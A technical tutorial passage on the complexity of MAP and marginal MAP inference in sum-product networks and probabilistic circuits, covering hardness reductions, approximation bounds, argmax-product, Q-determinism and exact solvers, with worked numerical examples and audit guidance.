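| A | (1, 0) | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |

Max-product keeps A and returns (1, 0), which has probability 0.40. The most likely state is (0, 1), with probability 0.27 + 0.24 = 0.51. Max-product misses it because it compares B and C with A separately instead of adding them together.

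Max-product exactly solves a different problem, which is finding the most likely combination of a state and a set of hidden choices. Mei, Jiang and Tu (2018), in *Maximum A Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks*, describe it in terms of "parse trees". A parse tree contains one child of every sum node it reaches and all children of every product node it reaches, so it records one complete set of hidden choices. The probability of a state is the total value of all the parse trees that produce it, whereas max-product finds the single tree with the highest value. In a medical model, that tree might give the most likely combination of a patient and the cluster the patient came from, which few auditors would want to know if the clusters have no meaning.

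Max-product's answer also depends on how the circuit divides its probability among components. Suppose we merge B and C into one component with weight 0.6, in which X1 is always 0 and X2 is 1 with probability 0.85. All four states keep the same probabilities, but the new circuit is deterministic, and max-product now returns (0, 1). Max-product can therefore return different "most likely" states for two circuits that represent the same distribution, and a developer who retrains a model may get a different answer even though the distribution has barely changed.

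### Why the problem is NP-hard

Finding the most likely state is hard even in very shallow circuits. Conaty and colleagues classify circuits by height, the largest number of edges on a path from the root to a leaf. A circuit of height 0 is a single leaf. At height 1, the root is either a mixture of distributions over one variable, whose values we can try in turn, or a product of independent leaves, which we can maximise one at a time. At height 2, a circuit can be a mixture of such products, like the three-component example. Conaty and colleagues prove that MAP is NP-complete at this height, even if there is no evidence and the graph is a tree.

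The problem is in NP because one evaluation of the circuit checks a proposed state. A reduction from the maximum independent set problem shows that it is also NP-hard. An independent set is a set of vertices in a graph, no two of which share an edge, and deciding whether a graph has one of a given size is a well-known NP-hard problem.

The reduction gives the circuit one binary variable and one component for each of the graph's n vertices. In the component for vertex i:

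- X_i is 1 for certain.
- The variable of every neighbour of i is 0 for certain.
- Every other variable is a fair coin.

If vertex i has n_i neighbours, its component contains n − n_i − 1 coins. The component's value is 1/2^(n − n_i − 1) at every state that meets its conditions and zero elsewhere. Its weight is 2^(n − n_i − 1)/c, where c is the sum of 2^(n − n_i − 1) over all vertices. Every component that is non-zero at a state therefore adds the same amount, 1/c, to that state's probability.

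The smallest interesting case is the path graph 1–2–3, in which vertex 2 is joined to both of the others. Vertices 1 and 3 have one neighbour each, so their components contain one coin. The component for vertex 2 has no coins. The three numbers are 2, 1 and 2, so c is 5 and the weights are 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5. Only four of the eight states have positive probability:

| State (X1, X2, X3) | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Probability | Independent set |
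|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/5 | {1} |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/5 | {2} |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/5 | {3} |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/5 | {1, 3} |

The most likely state, (1, 0, 1), encodes the largest independent set. Its probability is 2/5 because two components contribute 1/5 each. Every smaller non-empty independent set has probability 1/5.

The same correspondence holds for any graph. If the components for vertices i and j are both non-zero at a state, then X_i and X_j are both 1, so i and j cannot be neighbours. The vertices with non-zero components therefore form an independent set, and the state's probability is the size of that set divided by c. Conversely, setting the variables of an independent set of size v to 1 and the rest to 0 gives a state with probability v/c. The graph has an independent set of size v exactly when some state has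 probability at least v/c, so a fast algorithm for MAP would solve the independent set problem.

Max-product cannot distinguish between the components of these circuits, because they all have the same weighted maximum, 1/c. On the path graph, three components tie, and if max-product chooses component 2, its answer has half the probability of the most likely state.

Each component in the proof is trivial to maximise, so all the difficulty comes from the overlap between components. Conaty and colleagues note that the result therefore covers mixtures of deterministic circuits. MAP may be hard on such a mixture even when it is easy on every model in it. These mixtures arise in practice when developers train several models on random resamples of the data and average them to make the result more stable.

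Compatibility doesn't make this query tractable either. The circuits in the proof, like the three-component example, are structured decomposable and compatible with every smooth and decomposable circuit over the same variables.

Peharz had already given a direct proof of NP-hardness in his 2015 doctoral thesis, by reduction from maximum satisfiability, the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a formula as possible. According to Conaty and colleagues, the original proof was wrong because it encoded clauses as products. A product is non-zero only if all its factors are, whereas a clause needs only one true literal. Peharz published a corrected proof in a 2017 erratum. In the meantime, he and others had pointed out a shorter argument. Summing out the hidden class of a naive Bayes model, whose features are independent given the class, yields a sum-product network of height 2. Finding the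 most likely features in such a model was already known to be NP-hard, so the result holds despite the error in the first proof.

### How close an efficient algorithm can get

The reduction from independent sets also limits approximation. The table gives the best approximation factors that polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee. Each factor is the worst-case ratio of the highest probability of any state to the probability of the returned state. In the table, m is the number of internal nodes (sums and products), and s is the length of the full description of the circuit and the evidence.

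| Height | Achievable factor | Impossible unless P = NP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 (exact) | Not applicable |
| 2 | m − 1 | (m − 1)^e, for any e below 1 |
| 3 or more | 2^(0.53 s) | 2^(s^e), for any e below 1 |

At height 2, max-product is guaranteed to come within a factor of m − 1 of the best state's probability. In the main case, the root is a sum node with at most m − 1 internal children. The best state's probability is a sum of one term per child, and no term exceeds the largest weighted maximum, which max-product finds. The three-component example has four internal nodes, so the guaranteed factor is 3, although the actual ratio is about 1.28. For a mixture of 1,000 components, the guaranteed factor is 1,000.

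No efficient algorithm can do much better in the worst case. In the circuits built from graphs, m − 1 equals n, the number of vertices, and the probability of a state is proportional to the size of an independent set. An algorithm that always found a state with probability within a factor of √(m − 1) of the highest, for example, would also find an independent set within a factor of √n of the largest. Earlier work had shown that this is NP-hard, as is approximation within a factor of n^c for any c < 1.

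One more level makes the problem much harder. For height 3, Conaty and colleagues start with a circuit that encodes a logical formula with n variables and k clauses, each an "or" of three variables or their negations. Each clause allows seven of the eight possible settings of its three variables. The circuit has one component for each allowed setting, 7k in all, with equal weights. Each component fixes its three variables to that setting and gives every other variable a 50% chance of being true.

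A state matches exactly one of a clause's seven components if it satisfies the clause, and none if it violates it. The probability of a state is therefore proportional to the number of clauses it satisfies. The most likely state satisfies all k clauses if the formula is satisfiable and at most k − 1 otherwise. The maximum probability differs between the two cases by a factor of at least k/(k − 1), which is only about 1.01 for 100 clauses, so even a fairly accurate approximation might not distinguish them.

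Multiplying together q copies of the circuit, each with its own variables, under a product node widens the gap. The best probabilities multiply too, so the gap becomes (k/(k − 1))^q. With 100 clauses and 1,000 copies, the gap is about 23,000, while the circuit is only about 1,000 times larger. Because the gap grows exponentially with q and the circuit grows linearly, a polynomial number of copies makes the gap larger than 2^(s^e) for any e below 1. An algorithm with that approximation factor could then tell satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones.

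The copies make small errors accumulate, so an algorithm that loses 1% on each of the 1,000 copies loses a factor of about 23,000 overall. The exact answer is no harder to find, because one can maximise each copy separately. Large factors are easier to reach in circuits with many variables, and they can look worse than they are. If each copy has 20 variables, the best state of a satisfiable formula has a probability of about 2^−19,800, while a factor of 23,000 is less than 2^15. An auditor who compares complete states over thousands of variables should expect very large ratios even between states that differ in only a few places.

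Max-product still has an approximation guarantee for circuits of any height. At a sum node with d children, the largest term is at least 1/d of the sum, so replacing the sum with that term lowers the value by at most a factor of d. The overall error factor is at most the product of the values of d over all sum nodes, which Conaty and colleagues show is less than 2^(0.53 s). For a circuit with 100 two-way sum nodes, the bound is 2^100. The worst-case theory therefore leaves little room for a better guarantee, but it does not predict how large the error will be on a given circuit.

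Mei and colleagues independently proved the same limit, 2^(s^e), with a shorter proof. De Campos had shown in 2011 that marginal MAP is this hard to approximate on tree-shaped Bayesian networks, where ordinary MAP is easy. Mei and colleagues convert such a network, in linear time, into a sum-product network of proportional size. They then sum out the hidden variables and fold the results into the weights, which leaves a circuit over only the queried variables. Marginal MAP on the original network becomes ordinary MAP on this circuit, so ordinary MAP on sum-product networks is just as hard to approximate. They acknowledge that Conaty and colleagues' theorem is stronger, because it applies even to trees of height 3.

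### Testing each candidate on the whole mixture

Max-product fails on the three-component example because it scores each candidate with only one component. Conaty and colleagues propose a simple change called argmax-product. The algorithm works as before at leaf and product nodes, but at a sum node it evaluates the best state found at each child on the whole sum and passes on the one with the highest total.

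In the example, A's candidate is (1, 0), and B and C both have the candidate (0, 1). Their totals are 0.40 and 0.51, so argmax-product returns the correct state, (0, 1). The extra evaluations make its worst-case running time quadratic in circuit size, compared with linear time for max-product.

Argmax-product's improvement over max-product can be exponential. Conaty and colleagues give a small mixture in which the most likely value of a variable has probability 11/16, split equally among three components, while the other value gets 5/16 from a single component. Max-product returns the wrong value because each of the three parts is 11/48, which is less than 5/16. Argmax-product returns the right one, which is 2.2 times as likely. If a product node joins ten independent copies of this mixture, the ratio is 2.2^10, or about 2,700.

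Argmax-product can also fail, because the most likely state overall need not be the one it selects from any component. On the circuit for the path graph 1–2–3, if it breaks ties between the two values of a coin by choosing 0, it selects (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) from the three components. Each of these has probability 1/5, and the most likely state, (1, 0, 1), is never considered.

Conaty and colleagues also state that argmax-product never gives a less probable answer than max-product. This is true for a single mixture of products, where both methods choose among the same candidates, but it can fail when one sum node is a child of another. Suppose that a variable has four values and that the root gives equal weight to two sum nodes, U and V:

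| Value | U | V | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.425 |
| b | 0.45 | 0 | 0.225 |
| c | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| d | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Argmax-product passes up b from U and c from V. The root compares only these two and returns c, with probability 0.25. Now suppose U gets all its probability for a from one component but splits its probability for b equally between two others. Suppose also that V consists of two identical components of equal weight. Max-product then keeps a at U (0.40) and c at V (0.25), and returns a, the true optimum.

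On every circuit, however, the state that argmax-product returns has a probability at least as high as the value max-product computes at the root, so the worst-case factors in the table above also apply to argmax-product. Since max-product takes little compute, it makes sense to run both, evaluate the two resulting states on the full circuit, and keep the more probable one.

### How the two methods perform on real circuits

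In their first experiment, Conaty and colleagues built circuits from random graphs with 5 to 80 vertices and 10% to 60% of all possible edges, using 100 graphs for each setting. The circuits had 31 to 6,481 nodes. Argmax-product's answers were on average 1.04 to 3.96 times as probable as max-product's, depending on the setting. This average ratio was lowest for 80-vertex graphs with the most edges and highest for 80-vertex graphs with the fewest.

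The second experiment used circuits learned from ten standard datasets. With no evidence, the ratio ranged from 1.00 to 1.62 and was below 1.25 on eight of the ten. Fixing half of the variables to observed values made little difference on most datasets. The learned circuits were deeper than the synthetic ones, so depth alone does not determine how much the two methods differ. Size alone doesn't either, since the largest ratio came from a circuit with 20 nodes, while the largest circuit, with 13,513 nodes, showed no difference without evidence.

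The smaller ratios suggest that learned circuits usually have less harmful overlap than circuits designed to be hard. For example, one component may dominate near the most likely state, so that ignoring the others does no damage.

Mei and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they also ran an exact search. They learned circuits from twenty datasets and posed 1,000 problems on each. In one set of experiments, they fixed 70% of the variables as evidence and searched for the most likely values of the rest. The exact search finished every problem within ten minutes on six of the circuits, which had between 16 and 163 variables. On those six circuits, max-product found the true optimum in 738 to 998 of the 1,000 problems, and argmax-product did so in 984 to 1,000.

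These six circuits may be easier than average, since the exact search could handle them. On a seventh, learned from the Tretail dataset, max-product matched the best answer found by any method in 373 of 1,000 problems, so it was wrong in at least 627. Argmax-product matched the best answer in 980. On five larger circuits, with 500 to 1,058 variables, max-product matched the best known answer every time, although no method proved that those answers were optimal.

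Typical instances are therefore much easier than the worst case, but their difficulty varies widely. Max-product may be nearly always right on one learned circuit and usually wrong on another, so high accuracy on other circuits is weak evidence for a developer's claim about a particular model.

Argmax-product is more accurate but can be slow on large circuits. Conaty and colleagues noticed no important difference in running time on their synthetic circuits. In tests by Mei and colleagues, however, max-product took 0.02 seconds per problem on a circuit with about 960,000 edges, while argmax-product took almost eight minutes. On a circuit with 2.6 million edges, argmax-product had not finished after 50 minutes.

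### The most likely string of a hidden Markov model

Computational linguists met the same difficulty long before anyone defined sum-product networks. A hidden Markov model generates a string by moving through a sequence of hidden states and emitting symbols, such as words, along the way. Many state sequences can emit the same string, so the string's probability is the sum over all of them. The forward algorithm computes this sum efficiently. For strings of a fixed length, its additions and multiplications form a smooth and decomposable circuit.

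Max-product on the corresponding circuit easily finds the most likely pair of state sequence and emitted string. In this setting, it is called the Viterbi algorithm. Finding the most likely string is much harder, because a string can be the most likely without any single very likely state sequence if many moderately likely ones emit it. The three-component example is a tiny model of this kind if we treat X1 and X2 as two emitted symbols. The most likely pair goes through A and emits "10", but the most likely string is "01".

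*Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Disambiguation by means of Tree-Grammars* (Sima'an, 1996) proved a related hardness result for grammars. *Parsing Inside-Out* (Goodman, 1998) adapted the method to hidden Markov models and proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some string of a given length has probability at least p.

Goodman's proof also encodes a formula whose clauses each contain three terms, where a term is a variable or its negation. If there are f clauses and v variables, the model emits strings of f digits followed by v letters. Each digit is 1, 2 or 3 and indicates which term makes the corresponding clause true. Each letter is T or F and gives the value of one variable. The model starts by choosing one of 3f routes at random, one for each term of each clause. The route for a term sets the clause's digit to that term's number and sets the letter for the term's variable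 to the value that makes the term true. All other symbols are random.

Consider this formula with three clauses and four variables:

(not x1 or not x2 or x4) and (x1 or x3 or not x4) and (not x4 or x3 or x1)

The string 131FTFF makes x2 true and the other variables false. Its digits stand for the terms chosen to satisfy the three clauses, "not x1", "not x4" and "not x4", all of which are true. Three of the nine routes can therefore produce this string, each with probability 1/648, so its total probability is 1/216. A string with a false term chosen for any clause has at most two routes and a probability of at most 1/324.

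In general, a string has f routes exactly when its letters satisfy every clause and its digits identify true terms. The formula is satisfiable if and only if some string reaches the probability that f routes provide. Without the digits, a clause with two true terms would contribute two routes, which could make up for another clause that contributed none. The seven components per clause in the proof by Conaty and colleagues also prevent this double counting.

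Approximating the probability of the most likely string within any constant factor is also NP-hard, as Lyngsø and Pedersen (2001) show in *Complexity of Comparing Hidden Markov Models*. De la Higuera and Oncina (2011) review this work in *Finding the Most Probable String and the Consensus String*. They explain that finding the most probable translation of a sentence is NP-hard for probabilistic finite-state transducers, because the possible translations themselves form a probabilistic automaton. If the length of the string is not fixed in advance, the most likely string may be exponentially long.

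De la Higuera and Oncina also show that the problem becomes easier if the best string is reasonably probable. Their algorithm looks for a string with probability at least p by extending prefixes one symbol at a time and discarding every prefix whose total probability is below p. This never discards a qualifying string, because no string is more probable than any of its prefixes. At most 1/p prefixes of each length can survive, since their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. If p is 0.001, the algorithm keeps at most 1,000 prefixes of each length. But in Goodman's construction, with 50 clauses and 20 variables, the target probability is below 10^−29, so the bound is too large to be useful.

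The same search works on any sum-product network with discrete variables, because it needs only one marginal for each partial assignment. Even without determinism, it can easily find every state with a probability of at least 0.001, or prove that none exists. The problem is hard only when even the most likely state is extremely improbable, as is common in models with hundreds of variables.

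## Finding the most likely values of a few variables

One pass through a deterministic circuit finds the most likely joint state of all the variables not fixed by the evidence, a query called MAP. People often want the most likely values of only some of those variables. For example, a doctor may want to know which diseases a patient probably has, but not the most likely results of tests that nobody ran. This query, which sums over the possible test results, is called marginal MAP, and it is NP-hard even on deterministic circuits.

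### Why the order of summing and maximising matters

A marginal MAP query divides the variables into three sets. The evidence variables E have observed values e, the query variables Q are the ones whose values we want, and Z contains everything else. The answer is the assignment q that maximises

P(q, e) = Σ_z P(q, z, e)

Dividing by P(e) would give conditional probabilities without changing which q is most likely. If Z is empty, the query is MAP. If Q is empty, the query is an ordinary marginal, because there is nothing to maximise.

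To see what the sum changes, we can add a variable H to the three-component example, with the component's name as its value. Each product gets a third leaf, which is 1 if H names that component and 0 otherwise. Five states now have positive probability:

| State (H, X1, X2) | Probability |
|---|---|
| (A, 1, 0) | 0.40 |
| (B, 0, 1) | 0.27 |
| (B, 0, 0) | 0.03 |
| (C, 0, 1) | 0.24 |
| (C, 0, 0) | 0.06 |

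The new circuit is deterministic, because any value of H makes all but one of the root's children zero. Max-product is therefore exact, and it returns (A, 1, 0), with probability 0.40. But to find the most likely values of X1 and X2 alone, we must first add up the rows that differ only in H. The state (0, 1) then has probability 0.51, so it is more likely than (1, 0), which still has 0.40.

Exchanging the two operations gives a different number:

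max_x Σ_h P(h, x) = 0.51

Σ_h max_x P(h, x) = 0.40 + 0.27 + 0.24 = 0.91

Suppose someone draws a state from the circuit and we have to guess X1 and X2. The best fixed guess succeeds with probability 0.51. If we learn H before guessing, we can choose a different guess for each component and succeed with probability 0.91. Extra information never lowers the best chance of success, so the second probability is always at least as large as the first, but it measures how well we can guess when we know H.

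Park and Darwiche describe two shortcuts that practitioners use. One is to compute the MAP state and drop the unwanted variables, which gives the wrong answer, (1, 0), in the example. The other is to choose the most likely value of each query variable separately, which can produce an impossible combination. If the query variables are H and X1, the most likely value of H is A (0.4) and the most likely value of X1 is 0 (0.6), but component A never produces X1 = 0. The correct answer is H = A and X1 = 1, with probability 0.40.

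Papers use the names of these queries inconsistently. *Probably Approximately Correct Maximum A Posteriori Inference* (2026) uses "MAP" for the general problem, whether or not there are variables to sum out, so a claim of "exact MAP" may refer to either query. *Hardware-efficient tractable probabilistic inference for TinyML Neurosymbolic AI applications* (2025) defines MAP over a subset of the hidden variables and attributes the query's efficiency on deterministic circuits to a unique active path. However, determinism guarantees a unique path only when every variable has a value. Once we sum out H, the state (0, 1) activates both B and C.

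### The same problem as MAP without determinism

The example generalizes to a proof that marginal MAP on deterministic circuits is as hard as MAP on sum-product networks. Any sum-product network can be made deterministic by giving each sum node a variable that indicates the chosen child. Choi and colleagues describe this construction, which also needs some extra nodes to keep the circuit smooth. The resulting circuit is only polynomially larger, and summing out the added variables gives back the original distribution.

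Finding the most likely state of the original network is now a marginal MAP query on a deterministic circuit, with the original variables as Q and the names as Z. A fast algorithm for such queries would therefore solve MAP quickly on every sum-product network, a problem that is NP-hard by the reduction from independent sets.

Marginal MAP is also no harder than MAP without determinism. This follows from the linear-time procedure with which Mei and colleagues fold summed-out variables into the weights of a sum-product network:

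1. Enter the evidence at the leaves, and enter 1 at the leaves of the variables in Z.
2. Work upwards, computing the value of every part of the circuit that contains no query variable.
3. Multiply these values into the weights of the sum nodes above, and delete the parts they came from.

Suppose we observe X2 = 0 in the example and want the most likely value of X1, with H unknown. The leaves for X2 have the values 1, 0.1 and 0.2, so the three weights become 0.40, 0.03 and 0.06, and only the leaves for X1 remain. The new circuit gives X1 = 1 a value of 0.40 and X1 = 0 a value of 0.09, which are the correct joint probabilities with the evidence. Because the procedure preserves the probability of every candidate, any approximation guarantee for MAP also holds for marginal MAP.

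Summing out is therefore fast, but it generally destroys determinism. With the leaves for H set to 1, nothing separates B from C, and max-product on the remaining circuit returns (1, 0) again. Choi and Darwiche state as a lemma that a class of circuits allows fast marginal MAP if it allows both fast summing out, with a result in the same class, and fast MAP. Sum-product networks meet only the first condition, and deterministic circuits meet only the second.

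We can't always make the result deterministic again and keep it small, because some small sum-product networks have only exponentially large deterministic equivalents. Adding naming variables to one of these networks gives a small deterministic circuit, and summing those variables out gives back the original network's distribution.

### Exact complexity

The yes-or-no form of marginal MAP is NP^PP-complete on Bayesian networks. Park and Darwiche prove this by using the translation from formulas to networks described in the first section.

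The formula "x1 and (x2 or x3)" becomes a marginal MAP problem if x1 is the query variable and the evidence is that the formula is true. With x1 true, three of the four settings of x2 and x3 satisfy the formula, so the joint probability is 3/8. With k query variables, an assignment to them satisfies the formula for more than half of the settings of the remaining variables exactly when its joint probability with the evidence exceeds 1/2^(k+1), which is 1/4 here. Solving marginal MAP therefore decides whether any assignment to the query variables does this, which is the standard NP^PP problem. Marginal MAP stays this hard on networks with no evidence, only two-valued variables, and probabilities all very close to one half.

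On a smooth and decomposable circuit, a single marginal query gives the probability of a candidate assignment, so the counting part of this problem is easy. The yes-or-no version on these circuits is therefore in NP, and Choi and Darwiche show that it is NP-complete.

*New Results for the MAP Problem in Bayesian Networks* (de Campos, 2010 preprint, published 2011) proves that the search over candidates remains hard even on naive Bayes models, which are very simple. The three-component example with H is a naive Bayes model with H as the class.

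His proof encodes the problem of satisfying as many two-term clauses as possible. The model has one feature for each variable of the formula and two class values for each clause. For the clause "x1 or x2", one class value makes x1 true and leaves x2 to a coin flip, while the other makes x1 false and x2 true. Every setting of the variables that satisfies the clause matches exactly one of these class values, and the setting that violates it matches neither. Because the first class value involves one more coin flip than the second, the model has an extra feature that compensates for the difference. With the class summed out, the probability of a setting is proportional to the number of clauses it satisfies.

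So the query is NP-hard even with a single summed-out variable, if that variable's number of values can grow with the problem. De Campos also proves hardness for networks shaped like hidden Markov models in which no variable has more than five values. For this proof, he encodes the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each query variable assigns one number to a group, and the most likely assignment balances the sums best.

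| Model | Complexity of the yes-or-no problem |
|---|---|
| Any Bayesian network | NP^PP-complete |
| Naive Bayes, with no limit on the number of classes | NP-complete |
| Hidden Markov shape, at most five values per variable | NP-complete |
| Smooth and decomposable circuits, deterministic or not | NP-complete |

The problem is less hard on chains with few values than the rest of the table suggests, because it can be approximated well. For tree-like networks with a bounded number of values per variable, de Campos gives a polynomial-time algorithm that comes within any chosen percentage of the optimum.

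Park and Darwiche also measured how the order of operations affects standard exact algorithms for Bayesian networks. These algorithms remove variables one at a time, and a good order keeps the intermediate tables small. They can use any order for marginals or MAP, but for marginal MAP they must in effect do all their summing before they maximise. On 100 random networks of 100 variables each, the largest table had at most about 500,000 entries when the order was free. With 25 query variables, it had between about 8 million and 34 billion. Networks with very few or very many query variables were much easier than those in between.

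### Q-determinism and its one-pass algorithm

Determinism is not enough to make marginal MAP tractable, because telling a sum node's children apart may require the values of the summed-out variables. Q-determinism requires that the values of the query variables alone be enough to tell the children apart at every sum node that covers any query variable.

Write N_i(q) for the value of the i-th child with the variables in Z summed out. At such a node,

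max_q Σ_i w_i N_i(q) = max_q max_i w_i N_i(q) = max_i w_i max_q N_i(q)

The first equality holds because at most one term is non-zero for any q. The node can therefore pass up its best child, as in ordinary max-product. A sum node that covers no query variable has nothing to maximise, so it takes its usual weighted average. Product nodes multiply as before. This gives an algorithm that takes linear time:

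1. At each leaf for a query variable, enter the probability of its most likely value. At each leaf for an observed variable, enter the probability of the observed value. At all other leaves, enter 1.
2. Work upwards, multiplying at product nodes. At sum nodes that cover a query variable, keep the largest weighted child. At the other sum nodes, take the weighted average.
3. Go back down from the root along the kept children, and read the query values off the leaves.

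The example with H is Q-deterministic for Q = {H, X1} because H alone separates the components. With X2 summed out, the three weighted values are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the algorithm correctly returns H = A and X1 = 1. The circuit is not Q-deterministic for Q = {X1, X2} because the state (0, 1) is possible under both B and C. For this Q, the algorithm would return (1, 0).

Q-determinism is stricter than determinism at the nodes it covers, but it puts no condition on the others. Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023) point out in *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* that neither property implies the other. For instance, a medical circuit might branch on the diseases first and then, within each branch, mix overlapping clusters of symptoms. One pass through this circuit can find the most likely combination of diseases, but the circuit is not deterministic, and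 finding the most likely state of all the variables may be hard.

Evidence can relax the condition. Given observed values e, it is enough that q and e together leave at most one non-zero child at each sum node that covers a query variable. In MAP, every variable is either a query or an evidence variable, so ordinary determinism implies the relaxed condition.

A circuit can also fail the Q-determinism test and still allow an easy answer. Choi and colleagues describe a circuit over X1 and X2 whose root mixes two products with the same distribution over X2. The root is not Q-deterministic for {X2}, but X2 is independent of X1, so one can maximise over X2 separately and take the average at the root. They leave open exactly which circuits allow an answer in a single pass of sums and maxima. A developer's answer may therefore be right even when the circuit fails the test and the standard guarantee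 doesn't apply.

### Why one circuit cannot serve every set

A model with n variables has 2^n − 1 non-empty query sets, and a circuit that works for one set may fail for both a smaller and a larger one. Circuits that are Q-deterministic for every query set can represent very little.

Suppose a sum node over two binary variables has two non-zero children. To be Q-deterministic for {X1}, one child must fix X1 = 0 and the other X1 = 1. To be Q-deterministic for {X2} too, the children must fix X2 to different values. If the first child allows only (0, 0) and the second only (1, 1), the states (0, 1) and (1, 0) are impossible. Choi and colleagues show that a circuit that gives every state positive probability can be Q-deterministic for all sets of variables only if it treats all its variables as independent.

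Even two query sets can conflict. Suppose that neither set contains the other and that a sum node is Q-deterministic for both. Wang and Kwiatkowska prove that the node must then assign zero probability to some states, unless the variables common to both sets are enough to separate its children. They warn that zeros introduced only to make queries easy can bias what the model learns.

Some existing circuits are Q-deterministic for several nested sets. Wang and Kwiatkowska analyse a probabilistic sentential decision diagram over four variables that splits them into {V1, V2} and {V3, V4}. Its structure guarantees Q-determinism for 3 of the 15 non-empty subsets: {V1, V2}, {V1, V2, V3} and the full set. A circuit with the same splits that is only deterministic and structured decomposable is guaranteed to be Q-deterministic only for the full set.

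*Solving Marginal MAP Exactly by Probabilistic Circuit Transformations* (Choi, Friedman and Van den Broeck, 2022) notes that making an arbitrary existing circuit Q-deterministic is intractable. Imposing the property before training is easier. In Wang and Kwiatkowska's method, the developer lists the query sets in advance, and the method chooses which variables must separate the children of each sum node. These variables must belong to every listed set that overlaps the node's scope.

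The choice of sets can therefore limit what the model can express. If the developer lists "all diseases" and "all diseases and symptoms", the diseases belong to both sets and can separate the children. But if the sets are "all diseases" and "all symptoms", they share no variables, so no sum node that covers both a disease and a symptom can mix alternatives. The model then has to treat diseases and symptoms as independent, which makes it useless for diagnosis even though it would answer both queries quickly.

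### Recognising marginal MAP in an audit

An auditor can recognise these queries by looking for variables that appear in neither the evidence nor the answer. If the question asks for the most likely values of the rest, it is marginal MAP, even if its wording suggests something simpler. Three examples are:

- **"Which parts of the machine have probably failed?"** The model also contains internal signals that nobody measured. Park and Darwiche use a diagnosis problem of this kind to show why the most likely complete state is not a suitable explanation.
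- **"What could someone infer about a customer's private attributes from their purchases?"** The attributes are the query, the known purchases are the evidence, and all the unknown purchases have to be summed out.
- **"What does the most typical patient look like?"** This sounds like MAP. But if the model also records the ward and the time of admission, and the auditor wants a medical profile only, those variables have to be summed out.

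If the answer covers only a few variables, the auditor can compute the probability of every combination of their values without Q-determinism. For larger sets, the auditor should ask which query sets the developer planned for. Q-determinism is easy to confirm if every sum node that covers a query variable is a decision node that tests a query variable, because the auditor can see this in the graph.

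Many audit questions arise only after training, for example when a regulator asks about a group of attributes that the developer never considered. If that group is large and the circuit is not Q-deterministic for those attributes, the auditor has to use a search or approximation method, or build a new circuit. The auditor can still test an answer that the developer proposes, because computing one marginal gives its exact probability, and finding a more probable alternative proves it wrong.

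## Getting and certifying an answer when maximisation is hard

The exact probability of a proposed answer to a MAP or marginal MAP query takes only one pass to compute, and it is a lower bound on the highest probability that any answer reaches. To judge the proposal, an auditor also needs an upper bound, and the available methods differ mainly in the kind of upper bound they supply:

| What the user gets | Upper bound on the best probability | Typical source |
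|---|---|---|
| Proven optimum | Equal to the answer's own probability | An exact solver that finishes |
| Bound | Certain, but higher than the answer's probability | A one-pass bound, or an exact solver that runs out of time |
| Probabilistic certificate | Correct except with a stated failure probability | Random sampling |
| Unsupported guess | None | Max-product, argmax-product, neural networks |

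### Exact answers by branch and bound

MaxSPN, the exact solver that Mei and colleagues published in 2018, first folds the evidence and the summed-out variables into the circuit's weights, which leaves an ordinary MAP problem over the query variables. The solver then fixes these variables one at a time and keeps the best complete state found so far. Before exploring a partial assignment, it computes the assignment's marginal, the total probability of all states that extend it. If this total is no higher than the probability of the best state, none of those states can be better, so the solver discards them all.

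In a refinement called forward checking, the solver takes each value of each unfixed variable and computes the total probability of the states that have this value and agree with the choices already made. It can get all these totals in linear time from partial derivatives. The solver removes every value whose total is too low, then repeats the check, because each removal lowers some of the other totals.

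Suppose we run this on the three-component example, starting from max-product's answer, (1, 0), which has probability 0.40. The total for X1 = 1 is also 0.40, so no state with X1 = 1 can be more probable, and the solver removes that value. The total for X2 = 0 then falls from 0.49 to 0.09, so the solver removes that value too. Only (0, 1) remains, with probability 0.51, and the solver has proved it optimal without branching.

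The proof is easy to check. The states with X1 = 1 have a total probability of 0.40, the state (0, 0) has 0.09, and the only other state is the answer. For any circuit, a solver could similarly list one partial assignment for each region it discards. An auditor could then confirm the result by computing one marginal per entry and checking that the regions cover every state, although the list may be exponentially long.

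Branch and bound works poorly if even the best state is very improbable. Suppose the best state has probability 10^−12 and each choice halves the total probability of the remaining states. The total then falls below 10^−12 only after about 40 choices, by which point there may be a trillion partial assignments to examine.

To reduce the work further, Mei and colleagues' solver branches on the variable with the fewest remaining values and tries the most probable value first, which helps it find good states early. Every few levels, it also folds the fixed variables into the weights to shrink the circuit.

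Another set of tests on the twenty learned circuits again allowed ten minutes per problem, with 30% of the variables as query variables, 30% as evidence and 40% summed out. The solver finished every problem on six circuits, some of the problems on six others, and none on the remaining eight. The refinements made a large difference on some circuits. On the circuit for the Ad dataset, which has 1,556 variables, the solver finished none of the 1,000 problems with the basic marginal check and 373 with forward checking. Better ordering raised this to 970, and shrinking the circuit raised it to 980.

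### Exact answers by pruning and splitting

*Solving Marginal MAP Exactly by Probabilistic Circuit Transformations* (Choi et al., 2022) rewrites the circuit until a single pass gives the answer. The solver requires only smoothness and decomposability, so it also handles MAP on non-deterministic circuits.

The approach starts with an upper bound that Huang, Chavira and Darwiche introduced in 2006, computed in one pass through the circuit. Leaves for query variables take their highest value, Q-deterministic sum nodes keep their largest weighted child, and all other sum nodes take the usual weighted average. The bound is never below the true maximum, but it is above it if an average combines children that peak at different states. In the three-component example, the bound is 0.91, the sum of the three components' separate maxima.

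The solver tightens the bound by deleting edges that the best assignment cannot use. Choi and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit over three variables, in which X1 and X2 are the query and X3 is summed out. The part of the circuit for X1 = 1 has weight 0.6 and mixes two components:

- The first has weight 0.7 and sets X2 = 1 with probability 0.9.
- The second has weight 0.3 and always sets X2 = 0.

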